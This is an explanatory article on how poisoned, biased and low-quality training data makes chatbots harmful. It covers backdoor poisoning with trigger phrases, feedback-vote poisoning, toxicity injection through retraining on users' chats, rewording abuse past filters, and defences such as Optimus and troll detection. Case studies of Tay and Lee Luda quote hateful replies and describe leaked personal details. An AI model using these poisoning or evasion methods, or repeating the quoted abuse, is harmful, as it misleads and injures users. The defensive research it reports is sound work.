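# How bad training data makes chatbots give harmful answers, and how the data is checked

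## How a chatbot learns from data, and how the data goes wrong

A dialogue agent, or chatbot, is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Programmers once wrote the rules behind a chatbot's replies by hand. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn how to answer from text, including web pages, sample conversations and people's judgments of earlier answers. No one could read all of this text. Some of it is abusive, false or planted, and a chatbot that learns from it can insult its users, mislead them or give them dangerous advice. Compromised data is training data that is poisoned, biased or of low quality, whether or not anyone intended harm.

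### Where data enters

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. It lists Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), material from partner organisations, text that people wrote for training, and synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Some of the synthetic data came from OpenAI's earlier models, so a new model could learn an old model's bad habits.

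A pretrained model continues text, so developers fine-tune it to answer people. They train it on pairs of a context (the last few turns of a conversation) and a response (the reply the model should learn to give). NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes web text as large in quantity and low in quality, and fine-tuning sets as small and high in quality. A smaller set should be easier to check, but organisations often collect these examples from crowd workers and open-source communities, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the vetting as difficult enough to give attackers an opportunity.

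The next stage of training uses preference data. Raters pick the better of two replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is rewarded for replies that the second model scores highly. Anthropic's system card for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models mentions crowd workers who do this "preference selection". Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can supply the same kind of signal, since training makes upvoted replies more likely and downvoted ones less likely. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) used a few hundred malicious votes to plant false factual claims in small open models, although many researchers had thought this stage affected mostly tone and manners.

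Finally, developers can retrain a chatbot on its users' conversations after release. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) calls this dialog-based learning. In the version it describes, the chatbot is trained to produce only the human's turns, so that it does not reinforce its own mistakes. As a result, it can also learn abusive responses from its users.

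Companies still train chatbots on users' conversations, with conditions. OpenAI says it did not train GPT-6 Astra on chats with that model, but did train it on interactions with other products and services, naming ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) says Claude Opus 5 was trained on both kinds of data, from users who send feedback or otherwise allow it. Users previously had to turn on a setting to allow training on their chats, but from 25 September 2025 Claude.ai's terms permit it unless they turn the setting off, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* says that conversations a user deletes are not used in future training.

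Outsiders can tamper with pretraining data because anyone can put up a web page. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) says the later stages require access to a part of the pipeline that web users in general do not have. That claim seems too broad, since the attacker in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues needs only an ordinary account and a feedback button.

### What the training objective rewards

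For one context and response pair, Weeks and colleagues write the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \log M_\theta(r_t \mid c,\, r_{<t})$$

Here $c$ is the context, $r$ is the response, $|r|$ is its length in tokens, $r_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $r_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. $M_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its adjustable numbers (parameters) set to $\theta$, gives to the token that actually came next. The logarithm is zero when this probability is 1 and drops steeply as the probability nears zero. Training adds up this sum over all the pairs and gradually adjusts $\theta$ to raise the total, which doesn't measure whether the responses are polite or true.

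A toy example shows what follows, with invented counts. Suppose a chatbot's training set has 100,000 pairs, and in 50 of them the user has written some version of "I still don't get it". Forty-nine of the replies open with "Sure" and one opens with "Ugh". If $p$ is the probability of opening with "Ugh", the first tokens of those 50 replies contribute

$$49\log(1-p) + \log p$$

which is largest at $p = 1/50$, or 2%. Now some bored users add ten more replies that open with "Ugh". The contribution becomes $49\log(1-p) + 11\log p$, and its maximum moves to $11/60$, about 18%. Ten pairs are 0.01% of the training set, yet the rude opening is now nine times as likely.

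The opening word also affects the rest of the reply, because each token depends on the ones before it. If 9 of the 11 "Ugh" replies go on to call the user stupid, the full insult has a probability of $11/60 \times 9/11$, or 15%. A chatbot that always picks the most likely token would still open with "Sure" every time, but one that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would insult about one confused user in seven.

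A real network uses the same parameters for every kind of message, rather than keeping a separate tally for each. Rudeness towards confused users can therefore spread to other conversations, and polite text elsewhere in the data can reduce it. The effect can spread surprisingly far, as in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful example makes it behave harmfully in many other situations.

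### Poisoned, biased and low-quality data

Poisoned data is material that someone put in the training set to change what the model does. For example, a fraudster might contribute fifty exchanges to a public collection of customer-service chats. In each one, a customer asks how to report a stolen bank card, and the assistant politely gives the fraudster's phone number.

Biased data leans systematically in one direction, though often no single reply looks wrong. For example, in a set of career-advice chats, women who ask about a pay rise might mostly be advised to be patient, while men are advised to ask for one this week.

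Low-quality data is mistaken, careless or garbled. For example, someone on a forum might ask whether two cleaning products are safe to mix, and a stranger might wrongly guess that they are. If that exchange is copied to other sites, the error has more influence on the chatbot, because the training sum includes the question and answer once for every copy in the data.

*AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other American and allied agencies, treats malicious changes, statistical bias, inaccurate information and duplication as separate risks, and warns developers not to assume that web-scale datasets are clean. The boundaries between these risks are blurry, because a stranger's wrong guess and a deliberate lie have the same effect on the model's parameters if they use the same words. Intent matters more to people trying to find the bad material, because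 someone acting deliberately may study the filter and rewrite the text to get past it. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists noisy or biased data among the causes of hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false. It classes hallucination as mainly a reliability problem, with no attacker involved.

### Harm on any input, and harm on cue

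An attacker may try to make a chatbot unpleasant to everybody, which Weeks and colleagues call indiscriminate injection. Their real-world example is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in less than a day in 2016. An attacker can instead plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain cue, called the trigger. The trigger can be a string of nonsense that only the attacker would type, or something that ordinary people say. Weeks and colleagues give the example of a bot that bullies users who express certain political beliefs. Such a bot would behave normally with everybody else, including most testers.

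The amount of poison an attacker needs can be measured as a share of the training data, called the poisoning rate, or as an absolute number of poisoned items. Earlier work on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed rate, such as 0.1%. That would be reassuring, because the attacker would need 260 million tokens of poison for a training set of 260 billion tokens, and even more for larger models.

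Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead kept the number of poisoned documents the same across model sizes. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but with 100, none did. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's, so their share fell more than twentyfold while the effect stayed about the same.

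The toy chatbot illustrates what may be part of the reason. If a trigger phrase never occurs in the clean data, no polite replies to it compete with the poisoned ones. The poisoned documents remain the only evidence of what should follow the phrase, however much clean text on other subjects the developer adds. Souly and colleagues also point to larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples. Neither explanation applies to indiscriminate poisoning, where bad replies compete with good replies to the same messages and the share of poisoned data probably matters more.

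The figure of 250 is not fixed either. Gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and the largest run used 260 billion tokens, far fewer than the 10 trillion or more behind GPT-6 Astra. *SilentCall* (2026), which used fine-tuning to plant a hidden action in a model, also found that the number of examples mattered and their share of the training data did not, but it needed closer to a thousand examples.

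### Bad replies that have other causes

A chatbot trained on good data can still give a harmful answer. NIST separates attacks on training from attacks on a model in use, and accidental faults can be divided the same way. A user may write a prompt designed to get around the model's restrictions (a jailbreak). The company that deploys the chatbot (the operator) may have put a bad rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each conversation. For example, a shop might tell its bot never to mention product recalls. The chatbot may also run a live search, find a false page and repeat it.

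In all of these cases, the problem is in the text the model receives at that moment, and the same model answers properly without it. Bad training data changes the model's parameters, which are used in every conversation, so deleting the original web page after training doesn't fix the model. An investigator can therefore start by asking the question again in a new conversation, with no system prompt and no search. This test isn't conclusive, because removing the prompt may also remove the text that triggers a backdoor.

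One cause can also lead to another. A false page that a chatbot finds by search today may be in next year's pretraining data. The attack by Hillel and colleagues starts with a manipulative prompt, and the chatbot's answer becomes training data once the attacker upvotes it.

The term "contamination" is confusing here because researchers often use it for test questions that leak into training data, which is a different problem from data that makes replies harmful. Leaked questions make a model's test scores misleadingly high, and the remedy is to keep training and test sets apart, as the NSA guide also advises.

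### Checking content, origin and behaviour

A content check examines the text itself, usually with a classifier, a model that scores each item for abuse or other faults. An origin check examines provenance, the record of where an item came from and how it has changed. It can use cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that no longer match if someone alters the data. A behaviour check asks the trained model questions and examines the replies. The NSA guide calls for new testing each time new data or user feedback is added.

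The invented examples from earlier would need different checks. A toxicity classifier, which looks for abusive or hateful language, would miss the fraudster's exchanges because they are polite, but a record of who contributed them might raise suspicion. The bias in the career-advice set isn't visible in any single reply, but a tester could find it by asking the finished chatbot the same question as a woman and as a man.

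Two numbers describe how well a classifier works as a filter: its recall, which is the share of bad items it catches, and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items it flags by mistake. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a million pairs include 1,000 abusive ones, and that a filter has 95% recall and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless pairs. It removes 950 abusive pairs and misses 50. It also removes 19,980 harmless ones, so fewer than one in twenty of the pairs it removes are abusive. A stricter threshold would catch more of the 50 but discard more harmless pairs.

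Recall is the percentage of bad documents a filter catches, but a backdoor's success seems to depend on the absolute number that get through. If an attacker plants 5,000 documents, a filter with 95% recall still lets 250 through. The filter may also catch less than 95% of text that differs from the text the developer tested it on. Weeks and colleagues found that attackers could easily evade toxicity filters with off-the-shelf methods for rewording text.

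## Tay and other chatbots that learn from their users

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the way young Americans talk online. Anyone could chat with it on Twitter, Kik or GroupMe. Within a day, CNN reported, it was posting that Hitler had been right and that feminists should die. Microsoft took it offline on 24 March, after it had sent more than 96,000 tweets.

Tay did not need to learn from users to produce some of its worst tweets, so the common conclusion that the public taught it to be racist is only partly right.

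### What Tay repeated and what it may have learned

Tay had a "repeat after me" game that let users make it post any words they chose. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user trying to draw out an anti-Semitic remark. Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues, so the user turned to the game. Many of the most glaring tweets followed this pattern. A bot trained on flawless conversations would post the same words if it had the same game, so these tweets aren't evidence of bad training data. An engineer could stop them by removing the game.

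Other tweets are harder to explain. CNN reported that users also tricked Tay into agreeing with hate speech. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, reported that Tay denied the Holocaust when answering users' questions. Walker (2016), in *Reason* magazine, distinguished the game from Tay's ability to learn and quoted a developer's launch-day boast that "the more you talk to her the smarter she gets".

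A chatbot can agree with a user without having learned anything, if it continues the conversation in the direction the user has set. It would be better evidence of learning if some users taught Tay an insult and Tay later posted it to somebody who hadn't asked for it. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a personal blog, gives a reason to doubt that Tay learned from its users. Users of 4chan's politics board started trolling Tay at about 11:00 on the first day, and the blogger argues that the first few hours of this did not poison it. Then, at about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered "repeat after me" by chance. BuzzFeed News reported instead that Tay eventually produced hateful ideas on its own.

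According to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database, Tay posted two completely different opinions about Caitlyn Jenner in one conversation. This looks more like following each prompt than repeating something it had learned. Tay's team, which included editorial staff, also seems to have stepped in during the day to steer its replies, so some of the surviving tweets may be the editors' work.

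On Friday Microsoft apologised, blamed a "coordinated attack" and admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack". It never disclosed the exact flaw, so outsiders don't know whether it was the game, how Tay stored what users typed, or how soon that text affected its replies. CNN pointed to a likely gap. Microsoft said it had cleaned and filtered the public data behind Tay, but it did not seem to have applied the same filtering to what Tay picked up afterwards.

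The kind of users a bot attracts probably matters as much as its design. CNN noted that Microsoft's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce worked similarly to Tay, and that 40 million people were using it without the trouble Tay had. But Tay also had a predecessor, Bot or Not?, a 2014 game in which players guessed whether they were chatting with a person or a program. The program learned from those chats, and NDTV reported that it went wrong after the game spread on Reddit.

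Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March while testing it. The bot tweeted several times a second that users were too fast and should rest, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, according to Fortune (2016). This looks like an ordinary malfunction that didn't involve bad data.

### Toxic replies without an attacker

Tay's offensive replies could also have come from the public data that Microsoft started with. *Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022) measured how often two public chatbots gave toxic replies even though they did not learn from their users. One was a small version of BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook's AI researchers, and the other was a larger bot fine-tuned on tweets. The researchers sent both bots comments from 4chan's politics board and four Reddit forums. They scored every message and reply with Perspective API, a free toxicity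 classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw.

When the messages came from 4chan, around 8% of the replies were toxic. For BlenderBot, 5.2% of all exchanges paired a harmless message with a toxic reply, and 3.2% paired a toxic message with a toxic reply. The first figure is higher because the sample contained more harmless messages. A toxic 4chan message drew a toxic reply about 11% of the time, compared with about 7% for a harmless message. Some of the "harmless" 4chan messages may have contained coded abuse that the classifier missed. When the messages were Reddit comments, only 0.5% to 1.5% of exchanges paired a harmless message with a toxic reply.

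A toxic reply after release doesn't prove that users caused it. To find out, a developer needs to compare how often the bot gives toxic replies before and after it learns from users.

### Retraining on conversations with abusive users

Weeks and colleagues made this comparison in 2023, partly because so little technical information about Tay was available. They used two chatbots that were small even then. One was BART, a 140-million-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on everyday dialogues. The other was a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot, which its makers had tuned on curated conversations that emphasised empathy, knowledge and personality.

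Other chatbots played the users, since subjecting people to abuse raised ethical problems and would have cost too much. Each bot under test held 24,000 ten-turn conversations, and an automated abuser took part in a chosen share of them. The researchers then retrained the bot on a random half of the context and response pairs, and averaged the results of five such trials.

The abuser can type anything to the bot but can't choose its answers and has no access to the training process. The abuser can still teach the bot to give harmful replies, because retraining uses the user's turns as the responses to learn. Suppose the bot says "I went hiking on Saturday" and the abuser answers with an insult. In the training pair, the bot's remark is the context and the insult is the response. When a later user mentions hiking, the retrained bot has learned the insult as one possible reply.

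The context also includes the previous three turns, so a user who keeps sending abuse soon produces pairs in which abuse follows abuse. The bot can learn to answer both harmless and toxic messages with insults, but the harmless case is harder to teach because the bot's earlier training included polite conversations.

The table gives the percentage of toxic replies when the abuser was a chatbot that the researchers had trained on abusive Reddit exchanges.

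| Threads with an abuser | BART bot, harmless messages | BART bot, toxic messages | BlenderBot, harmless messages | BlenderBot, toxic messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 37.8 | 2.7 | 24.4 |
| 30% | 22.0 | 60.5 | 7.6 | 40.1 |
| 40% | 35.4 | 66.5 | 8.7 | 42.9 |

The researchers also tried two other abusers. With an abuser in 1% of threads, at most 0.2% of replies to harmless messages were toxic, compared with 4.6% to 14% of replies to toxic messages. A tester who sent only harmless messages would therefore have seen almost no toxic replies.

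The damage grows with the poisoned share of the data, as expected for an indiscriminate attack. Because the training set stayed the same size, the number of poisoned examples rose with the share, so the experiment can't show which of the two increased the damage.

The content of the abuse also made a large difference. When the abuser pasted in random toxic tweets, the BART bot gave toxic replies to only 1.5% of harmless messages, even when this happened in 30% of threads. The 22% rate came from insults that fitted the conversation. Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot held up better because of its empathetic training data. That's plausible, but the two bots also differ in size and in much of their other training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

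All these figures are probably too low. The classifier that counted toxic replies caught only about 66% of those in its own test set, because the researchers had tuned it to avoid false alarms. If it caught the same share of the bots' toxic replies, the true rate would be nearer 32% than the reported 22%.

The researchers also planted a backdoor triggered by an ordinary word. When 30% of threads were poisoned, the BART bot gave toxic replies to 90% of harmless messages that contained the word and to about 3% of those that didn't. BlenderBot resisted this attack when the abuse was varied but not when it was repetitive, though repetitive abuse is easier for a developer to notice.

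### Filtering the conversations

The obvious defence is to run a toxicity classifier over the conversations and remove whatever it flags before retraining. When Weeks and colleagues tried this with 30% of threads poisoned, the BART bot's rate of toxic replies fell from 22% to zero for harmless messages and from 60.5% to 5.9% for toxic ones.

The zero is slightly suspicious because the same classifier filtered the data and graded the bot, so it could neither remove nor count abuse it didn't recognise. But the researchers also tried Perspective API as the filter, kept their own classifier as the grader, and got 0.04%, so the filter does seem to have worked against this abuse.

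Screening the training data worked much less well when the attacker reworded the abuse to get past it. The bot again gave toxic replies, to 8% of harmless messages and 37% of toxic ones. Screening the bot's replies as well reduced these rates to 1.7% and 18%.

An attacker may not need to reword anything to get past a filter that was trained too narrowly. The researchers trained one filter only on insults, leaving out threats and other kinds of toxic language. Recall, the share of toxic language the filter caught, fell from 97% to 70% on the BART bot's data and from 96% to 60% on BlenderBot's.

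At the recommended threshold of 0.9 out of 1, Perspective API caught only 17% of the abuse, so Weeks and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.5. The low detection rate matters beyond this experiment because many developers relied on the tool. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data, according to a Jigsaw manager in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

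Perspective API will operate until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers users no help in moving to another tool. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the API and found faults directly relevant to filtering conversations.

Perspective scores a short text by itself, so it gives a reply the same score whatever the user said before. Suppose someone tells a chatbot they don't see the point of going on, and it answers "Ha, Mondays are like that!" The answer is cheerful and contains no rude words, and it is dangerous only because of the message before it. The tool can also mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which it labelled replies that argue against hate as hateful. A filter with this fault could delete the examples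 that would teach a chatbot to argue against hate.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, and the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Two developers who used the filter at the same threshold but at different times could therefore have kept quite different conversations. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rerun the old measurements, including those of Si and colleagues.

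### Replacing bad replies instead of deleting them

Weeks's co-author Aravind Cheruvu and others later built Optimus, a defence designed on the assumption that the classifier will miss things. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2025) tested it on BART, BlenderBot and LLaMA-2-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta.

Optimus starts with a classifier, by default a language model that already refuses harmful requests. The developer shows it a conversation and asks whether it is safe to write the next turn. If the answer is "no", the context and its reply are marked as toxic. Optimus then keeps the context but replaces the toxic reply with a harmless one, either a stock apology or an empathetic reply that another model writes for that context. The developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the repaired data.

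The last step is Direct Preference Optimization, a way of training on preferences without a second model to score the replies. For each flagged context $x$, it compares the replacement reply $y_h$ with the original toxic reply $y_t$, and training tries to make this quantity large:

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_h \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x)}\right)$$

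Here $\pi$ is the probability the chatbot gives a reply, and $\pi_0$ is the probability given by a frozen copy made before this step. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the chatbot stays to the copy. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and $\sigma$ is 1/2. If the replacement becomes twice as likely and the toxic reply half as likely, then with $\beta = 1$ the bracket equals $\log 4$ and $\sigma$ rises to 4/5. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, which only raises the probability of good replies, this step also lowers the probability of bad ones.

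The researchers mixed two kinds of toxic data into the training sets. One set contained 30% offensive replies, such as insults and threats. Another contained 10% harder cases, in which the reply agreed with an abusive message, expressed a biased opinion or ignored signs that a user was at risk. The table shows the percentage of LLaMA-2-Chat's replies to toxic contexts that were toxic, with the default classifier and empathetic replacements.

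| Training data and method | Offensive replies | Harder cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No toxic data added | 8.8 | 13.1 |
| Toxic data, no defence | 50.8 | 59.6 |
| Flagged pairs deleted | 28.2 | 44.1 |
| Flagged replies replaced | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| Replacement and preference training | 1.2 | 3.2 |

Deleting the flagged pairs left more than half of the problem. One likely reason is that the model's only remaining examples of how to answer such messages are the toxic pairs the classifier missed. A replacement gives the model a decent reply to the same kind of message, which helps counter those missed pairs.

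With this classifier, replacement alone brought toxicity below the level of the clean data. Preference training mattered more when the classifier was poor. OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 37% of the replies that ignored a user at risk, and Perspective API caught 20%. With Perspective as the classifier, preference training cut toxic replies in the harder cases from 16.9% to 7.7%.

Optimus had mixed results in a stress test by Cheruvu and colleagues, although they say it tolerates extreme classifier failures. They reduced the classifier's recall to 15% for one type of harder case at a time. When that type was biased opinions or ignored risks, the rate of toxic replies stayed near or below the clean-data level. When it was agreement with abuse, the most common type, the rate reached 46%, compared with about 60% with no defence.

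The researchers also repeated the 2023 retraining attack on the BART bot, a very small model, using reworded abuse. The bot gave toxic responses to 18% of toxic messages when both the training data and the replies were screened, and to 0.6% with Optimus. For messages containing the backdoor trigger, the figures were 16% and 0.04%. In one comparison on LLaMA-2-Chat, Optimus roughly doubled the training time, from 1.2 to 2.5 hours, not counting the time to write the replacement replies.

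### Judging users as well as messages

Optimus and the filters before it check each exchange separately, but trolls rarely send just one message. A message such as "you people always say that" is ambiguous on its own. If the same user's nine other messages are insults, a developer has good reason to leave it out of the training data too.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested this idea at Meta with BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot that the company had put on a public web page. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, had set out a plan to keep training the chatbot on the conversations it collected there.

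In their main experiment, Ju and colleagues trained a safety classifier, not the chatbot itself. Simulated users supplied 200 messages, about ten each, and labelled them safe or unsafe, much as real users rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Half the users were honest, and the other half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The trolls raised the classifier's error rate from 4% to 31%.

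To find the trolls, the researchers split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and used it to predict the labels in the remaining part. They repeated this for each part. Dropping every label that disagreed with the prediction brought the error down to 19%. Dropping everything from users who disagreed with the predictions too often was worse, at 23%, because even these trolls were right a fifth of the time. The best method discarded all labels from the worst users and only the suspicious labels from everyone else. Its error rate was 12%, compared with 8% for a perfect troll detector.

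This method caught 83% of the trolls' bad examples, but 46% of what it removed was good data. When there were no trolls, it raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

Ju and colleagues use the term "gaslight trolls" for users who send only unsafe messages, worded to be hard to recognise as unsafe, and mark every one as safe. None of the methods improved on ordinary training against these trolls. The error rate was 21% with ordinary training and 28% with the combined method. It rose to 38% with the method that drops whole users, even though everything that method removed came from trolls. The researchers suspect that the lopsided data and the lack of any correctly labelled examples of such messages are part of the problem.

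Real conversations resemble this difficult case, because users don't label their own messages and a training process may treat them all as acceptable. For the test on BlenderBot 3, the researchers therefore used a ready-made safety classifier. They scored each message by combining the classifier's result for it with the average for the user's other messages. This identified bad messages better than scoring each one alone, though the test covered only 527 messages from 81 conversations. Bad messages were common in the wider set of BlenderBot 3 chats. Crowd workers judged 31% of the human messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those, or about one in eight of all human messages, to be rude or inappropriate.

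### Chats as training data today

Conversations with current assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can be used for training, depending on users' settings. Weeks and colleagues also named Replika, a companion app with more than 10 million downloads. In 2023, it trained on users' conversations to personalise its replies.

The large assistants seem to learn from users more slowly than Tay was meant to. Since GPT-6 Astra's training data included no chats with Astra itself, abuse typed to it could affect only a later model or update. The delay gives the company time to filter conversations and look for suspicious accounts. Privacy settings don't keep abuse out of the training data, since someone who wants to corrupt a chatbot has no reason to opt out of sharing their chats for training.

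## Luda, a companion chatbot trained on private messages

A chatbot can insult people even if nobody has tampered with its training data. On 23 December 2020, the Seoul startup Scatter Lab released Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda), a Facebook Messenger chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. It attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks. In early January, 85% of its users were teenagers, according to Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection*. By then, people were sharing screenshots of Luda calling lesbians disgusting, and there were reports that its replies contained real people's names and bank details. Scatter Lab suspended it on 11 January 2021.

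Some users tried to corrupt Luda, mostly by drawing it into sexual conversations. But The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) reported that Scatter Lab's chief executive rejected the comparison with Tay, because Luda did not immediately learn from its users. If that's right, the trouble came from the messages Scatter Lab used to build Luda.

### How Luda chose its replies

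Scatter Lab already ran two apps, Science of Love and Text At, that analysed people's relationships. Users submitted their conversations from KakaoTalk, South Korea's most popular messaging service. Science of Love then estimated how much affection the partners felt for each other.

The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, later found that Scatter Lab had trained Luda's models on 9.4 billion items from about 600,000 of these users. English-language reports call the items either conversations or messages, but Park (2021), in the Korean law-journal article *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, identifies them as sentences. The average of about 15,700 items per user is plausible for sentences sent by couples who text every day, but not for separate conversations.

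Luda didn't write its own replies. It picked them from a store of about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had typed in real chats. Yoon (2023), in *이루다 Overview*, a set of university seminar slides, describes how this worked. A language model trained on chats turned the conversation so far into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program used the embedding to retrieve a shortlist of sentences from the store, then scored each one as a possible next reply. Luda sent the sentence with the highest score:

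$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in D} s(c, r)$$

Here $c$ is the conversation so far, $D$ is the shortlist, and $s(c, r)$ is the score of candidate reply $r$.

The 9.4 billion training sentences influenced the scores, and the 100 million stored sentences limited what Luda could say, so prejudice in either set could do harm. A rare insult is also more dangerous in this design than in a chatbot that picks its words at random according to their probabilities. If an insult that one person typed once scores highest for a certain question, Luda will send it every time someone asks that question.

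### Where the prejudice came from

When a user mentioned lesbians, Luda replied, "I really hate them, they look disgusting, and it's creepy." It also used a racial slur for Black people and answered a question about trans people with "Yuck, I really hate them", according to The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it 'really hates lesbians'* (2021).

The slur was almost certainly in the store, which means somebody had typed it in a private chat. The other two replies are harder to trace because they don't name the group they insult. Someone may have written "I really hate them, they look disgusting" about lesbians or about something unrelated, such as cockroaches. Scatter Lab stored the sentences separately from their conversations, so a person reading the store could not have told which.

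If the sentence was about cockroaches, the scoring was at fault for rating it a good answer to a question about lesbians. Yoon's slides suggest how that could happen. Scatter Lab tuned the scoring on ratings of whether a reply makes sense and is specific to the conversation, known as SSA. A hateful answer can score well on both. The company also removed duplicates, low-quality sentences and sentences that didn't suit Luda's persona, but none of these steps screens for prejudice.

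Luda had a keyword filter at launch, but the chief executive admitted that such a filter could not stop every inappropriate conversation. Goo, Nam and Song (2022) later studied abusive language in Korean messenger chats. They found that hateful and discriminatory remarks, most often about nationality, race or gender, usually took the form of phrases or longer passages and tended to run through a whole conversation rather than one sentence. Word lists do poorly for this reason, and a filter would need to check the user's question and the proposed reply together.

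A test on questions about minorities would probably have caught the problem before launch. A tester could have asked what Luda thought of lesbians in twenty different wordings, then done the same for trans people, Black people and disabled people. Since every reply came from a shortlist, the tester could also have read the runners-up. These matter for the repair too, because if a developer deletes only the offending sentence, the next-highest one replaces it and may be just as hateful. Scatter Lab's statement in the Buaeri article *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* says it found some discriminatory expressions during beta testing, so it knew of the risk.

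Business leaders disagreed about whether Scatter Lab was to blame. Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021) quotes Namgung Hoon, the head of Kakao Games, who argued that Luda was not guilty of embodying young people's prejudices. Lee Jae-woong, former head of the car-sharing company Socar, thought Scatter Lab was responsible and should have corrected its biased data. Lee has the better case. Luda may well have imitated its sources accurately, but it turned a remark that one person made to a partner into an answer available to hundreds of thousands of strangers, including members of the group the remark insulted.

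### Names and addresses in the replies

Luda copied its replies from stored sentences, so any personal detail left in them could reach a stranger. Kim reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that Luda's answers included app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers.

Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that Scatter Lab maintained it had removed identifying details from the store. The company had also admitted that its software missed some names. But the regulator found that Scatter Lab had done nothing to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the sentences it used to train the models. Both accounts could be true if the company filtered the store but not the training set.

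The automatic removal left some personal details in the chats. From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab kept 1,431 sentences from users' chats publicly available on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Cho reports in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy* that the company said software had removed the real names but missed some. The regulator found 22 names without surnames and 34 place names, down to the district or neighbourhood, along with people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers.

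That is one name in every 65 sentences. At the same rate, the store would have contained about 1.5 million names. This is a rough guess from a small sample, and Scatter Lab may have treated the store differently. But it suggests that a useful check would have taken little work, since anyone who read 1,000 random sentences from the store could have expected to find about 15 names.

Phone and account numbers follow regular patterns, so a simple search finds most of them. Names are harder to remove, partly because many Korean given names, such as Haneul ("sky"), are also ordinary words.

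Even if every personal detail were removed, a bot that copies people's messages could still reveal something private. Suppose a woman once wrote to her boyfriend, "I only told my sister about the baby." The sentence contains no name, number or address, but he would recognise it if Luda sent it to him. Removing personal details also leaves in prejudiced messages such as "Yuck, I really hate them", which contain no such details.

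### What counted as consent

On 28 April 2021 the regulator found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) divides the total into a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million won. The penalty was South Korea's first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information.

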